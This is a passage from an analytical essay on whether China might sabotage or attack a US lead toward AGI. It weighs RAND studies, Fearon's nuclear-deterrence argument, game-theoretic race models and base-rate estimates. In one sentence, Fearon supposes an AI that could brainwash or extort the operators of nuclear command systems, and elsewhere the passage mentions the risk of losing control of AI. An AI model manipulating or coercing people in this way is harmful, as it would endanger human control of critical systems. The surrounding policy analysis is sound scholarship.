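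If they are right, the United States would be more likely to attack China after reaching AGI than China would be to attack the United States beforehand. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know the technology works and might have new weapons, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act without knowing whether the technology would work.

*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the paper's four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected an irreversible shift that left them at an enemy's mercy and thought they could stop it without a general war.

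China's history is useful for only some of these variables. It shows that leaders worried more about a wider war and economic isolation than about casualties. Stalin's 1950 message to Mao also shows how a belief that conflict is inevitable can become an argument for fighting. The history offers almost no evidence on the first variable, because China's leaders are not known to have ever thought that a rival was about to gain permanent dominance through technology.

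In a chapter on deterring such attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND analyst Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what it can do. A leader who wrongly expected a rival to gain overwhelming power might attack, while one who wrongly dismissed AGI would do nothing. A series of RAND exercises gives this some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. But these participants were advising the US government, so the exercises are not evidence of what Chinese officials would do.

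Mueller also thinks China might not want to stop the United States. Beijing might prefer to be a "fast follower," letting American companies do the expensive pioneering work, stealing the results and putting them to use sooner. Sabotage would then damage the source China was copying from. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Both possibilities are more persuasive because they fit China's earlier responses to American technology.

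But following fast works only while copying keeps the gap small. Delaney points out that China has fewer advanced chips, so it might fall behind even with a stolen copy of the best American model. Sabotage would then look more attractive, and Mueller thinks deniable attacks would be hard to deter. Some cost so little that a small chance of success might justify them. But an attack small enough to hide would probably do limited damage.

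This gives the United States a reason to spread out its datacenters and build spare capacity. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry more resilient, partly for this reason. They think the danger comes from an all-out race in which each country expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Resilience would make an attack less useful to a government that expected this, though it wouldn't change the expectation.

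### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict sabotage because they think a country with superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in another chapter of the same volume. He argues that China could still destroy American cities after falling far behind in AI, so the United States could not safely invade it or force it to give up anything vital. The United States can't safely invade North Korea either, even though North Korea has a tiny economy. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the winner may be whoever cares enough to accept more risk.

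Fearon thinks AGI would change this only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would be very difficult because China has about 600 nuclear warheads. If an American attack had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, six would survive on average, and if the results were independent, the chance that none survived would be about 0.2 percent (0.99^600). The United States also couldn't test such an attack in advance, so its leaders would have little reason to trust an AI's prediction that it would succeed.

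The results might not be independent, because a cyberattack on China's command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon proposes isolating these systems more thoroughly from outside networks. He admits that he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who run them, though he considers such powers fanciful. He also notes that a desperate state could get around missile defense by smuggling nuclear weapons into its enemy's territory.

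If Fearon is right, Beijing could lose the AI race without having to fear invasion, which would remove one of the best reasons to risk a war. China could also protect itself without attacking anyone, by continuing to enlarge its nuclear arsenal and hiding it better.

Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons offer protection does not cover Taiwan. He accepts that AI could help a country seize or defend territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent. If Chinese leaders expected American AI to put Taiwan permanently out of reach, their nuclear weapons would do little to reassure them. Mueller's argument also implies that even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders in Beijing may not agree with him.

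### A breakthrough without a clear date

In October 1950 Chinese leaders could follow the UN advance toward the Yalu on a map, but they might never get such a clear signal of a rival's AI breakthrough. In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes describes four phases of competition: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases could blur together if AGI's arrival is "neither discrete nor observable." He adds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country might fail to turn it into wealth and power.

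Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, in which case China would never face one obvious moment when it had to attack or lose. He writes that, according to most reports on official Chinese thinking, the country's experts do not expect China to be at a profound disadvantage soon, and they consider putting AI to use at least as important as having the best model. If so, Beijing does not yet hold the belief that would make an attack tempting.

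China may not hold back just because a rival's AI progress is slow. Delaney notes that China could deter the United States without announcing a precise limit, much as NATO leaves Russia unsure which aircraft it would shoot down. Uncertainty can also cause false alarms. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other's AI projects with almost paranoid intensity. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the war scare of October 2020.

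Delaney argues that sabotage is most likely if an American lead grows over months or a few years. If AI improved too quickly, China might not notice in time, and if it improved too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Mazarr is less worried, mainly because he expects slow, uneven progress. His case would be weaker if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically.

### What the race models assume

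Game theorists have modeled how the United States and China would act if each pursued its own interests. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by harming the other, no matter what the other side does, even though both would gain from cooperating. In Root's version, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other.

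Suppose, for example, that each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 point if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 points and the other gets none. Whatever the other country does, each gains one point by choosing sabotage, scoring 4 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. Both therefore choose it and get 1 point instead of 3. But if sabotage also brought an expected penalty of more than one point, for instance through retaliation, neither would choose it.

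Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes to the model, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is somewhat surprising, because players who meet again can punish cheating, which often helps them cooperate. When Root includes risks that threaten both countries, such as losing control of AI, cooperation can become possible.

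*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, models two identical countries. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by paying less attention to risks. Only one country gets AGI first, but the other also benefits once the technology spreads. Each tends to speed up if being first is worth more than the added danger. If the danger is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

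Neither country can attack the other in this second model, so it can't predict whether China would attack. The loser also benefits in this model, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the loser to be at the winner's mercy. The models show what follows from such assumptions, but not which of them China's leaders hold. Root's prediction of mutual sabotage is therefore only as reliable as his estimate of what Beijing thinks it would gain and lose.

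### Counting past cases

A forecaster who counts past cases instead of weighing these arguments will get a different estimate depending on which cases are included. China used force in six of its 23 territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005, or 26 percent. It did not attack in response to any of the six American technological advances described earlier, and applying Laplace's rule to that record gives an estimate of 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent.

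The Matador missiles complicate the second count, because China learned of the plan to base them on Taiwan the year before it shelled Jinmen and Matzu. If the missiles count as a seventh advance and the shelling counts as a response to them, the rule gives 2 in 9, or 22 percent. If the shelling doesn't count as a response, because China fired on islands and not on the missiles, the estimate falls to 1 in 9, or 11 percent.

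| Cases counted | Uses of force | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial disputes, 1949–2005 | 6 of 23 | 26% (simple share) |
| Six American advances | 0 of 6 | 12.5% (Laplace) |
| With the Matadors as a case of force | 1 of 7 | 22% (Laplace) |
| With the Matadors as a case without force | 0 of 7 | 11% (Laplace) |

None of these figures is a forecast of an attack on American AI. The 26 percent is the share of disputes over land in which China used force at least once, and some of those disputes lasted several decades. The 12.5 percent comes largely from the two imaginary cases that Laplace's rule adds, one with an attack and one without. If the forecaster added half a case of each kind, another common choice, the estimate would fall to 7 percent. With so few real cases, Laplace's method leaves a 5 percent chance that the true rate is above 35 percent.

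The estimates depend heavily on the forecaster's choices. Reclassifying the Matadors doubles the estimate from 11 to 22 percent without any new information about China. The larger gap, between the estimates for land and technology, comes from a disagreement about what kind of event an AI breakthrough is, which counting more cases can't settle.

Delaney's estimates are much higher. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through cyberattacks, sabotage or worse. The chance of both is 42 percent. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down, so the whole sequence has a probability of about 25 percent. This is close to the share of territorial disputes in which China used force,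 but the similarity is a coincidence because the two numbers measure different things.

If the forecaster kept Delaney's 70 percent but replaced the first 60 percent with 12.5 percent, the chance of a damaging Chinese attack would fall from 42 percent to about 9 percent. Delaney could object that China did not expect to become powerless in any of the six earlier cases. A skeptic could answer that his 60 percent rests on strategic logic, not past cases. Both would be right, so a forecaster should treat 9 and 42 percent as the results of different assumptions and not average them.
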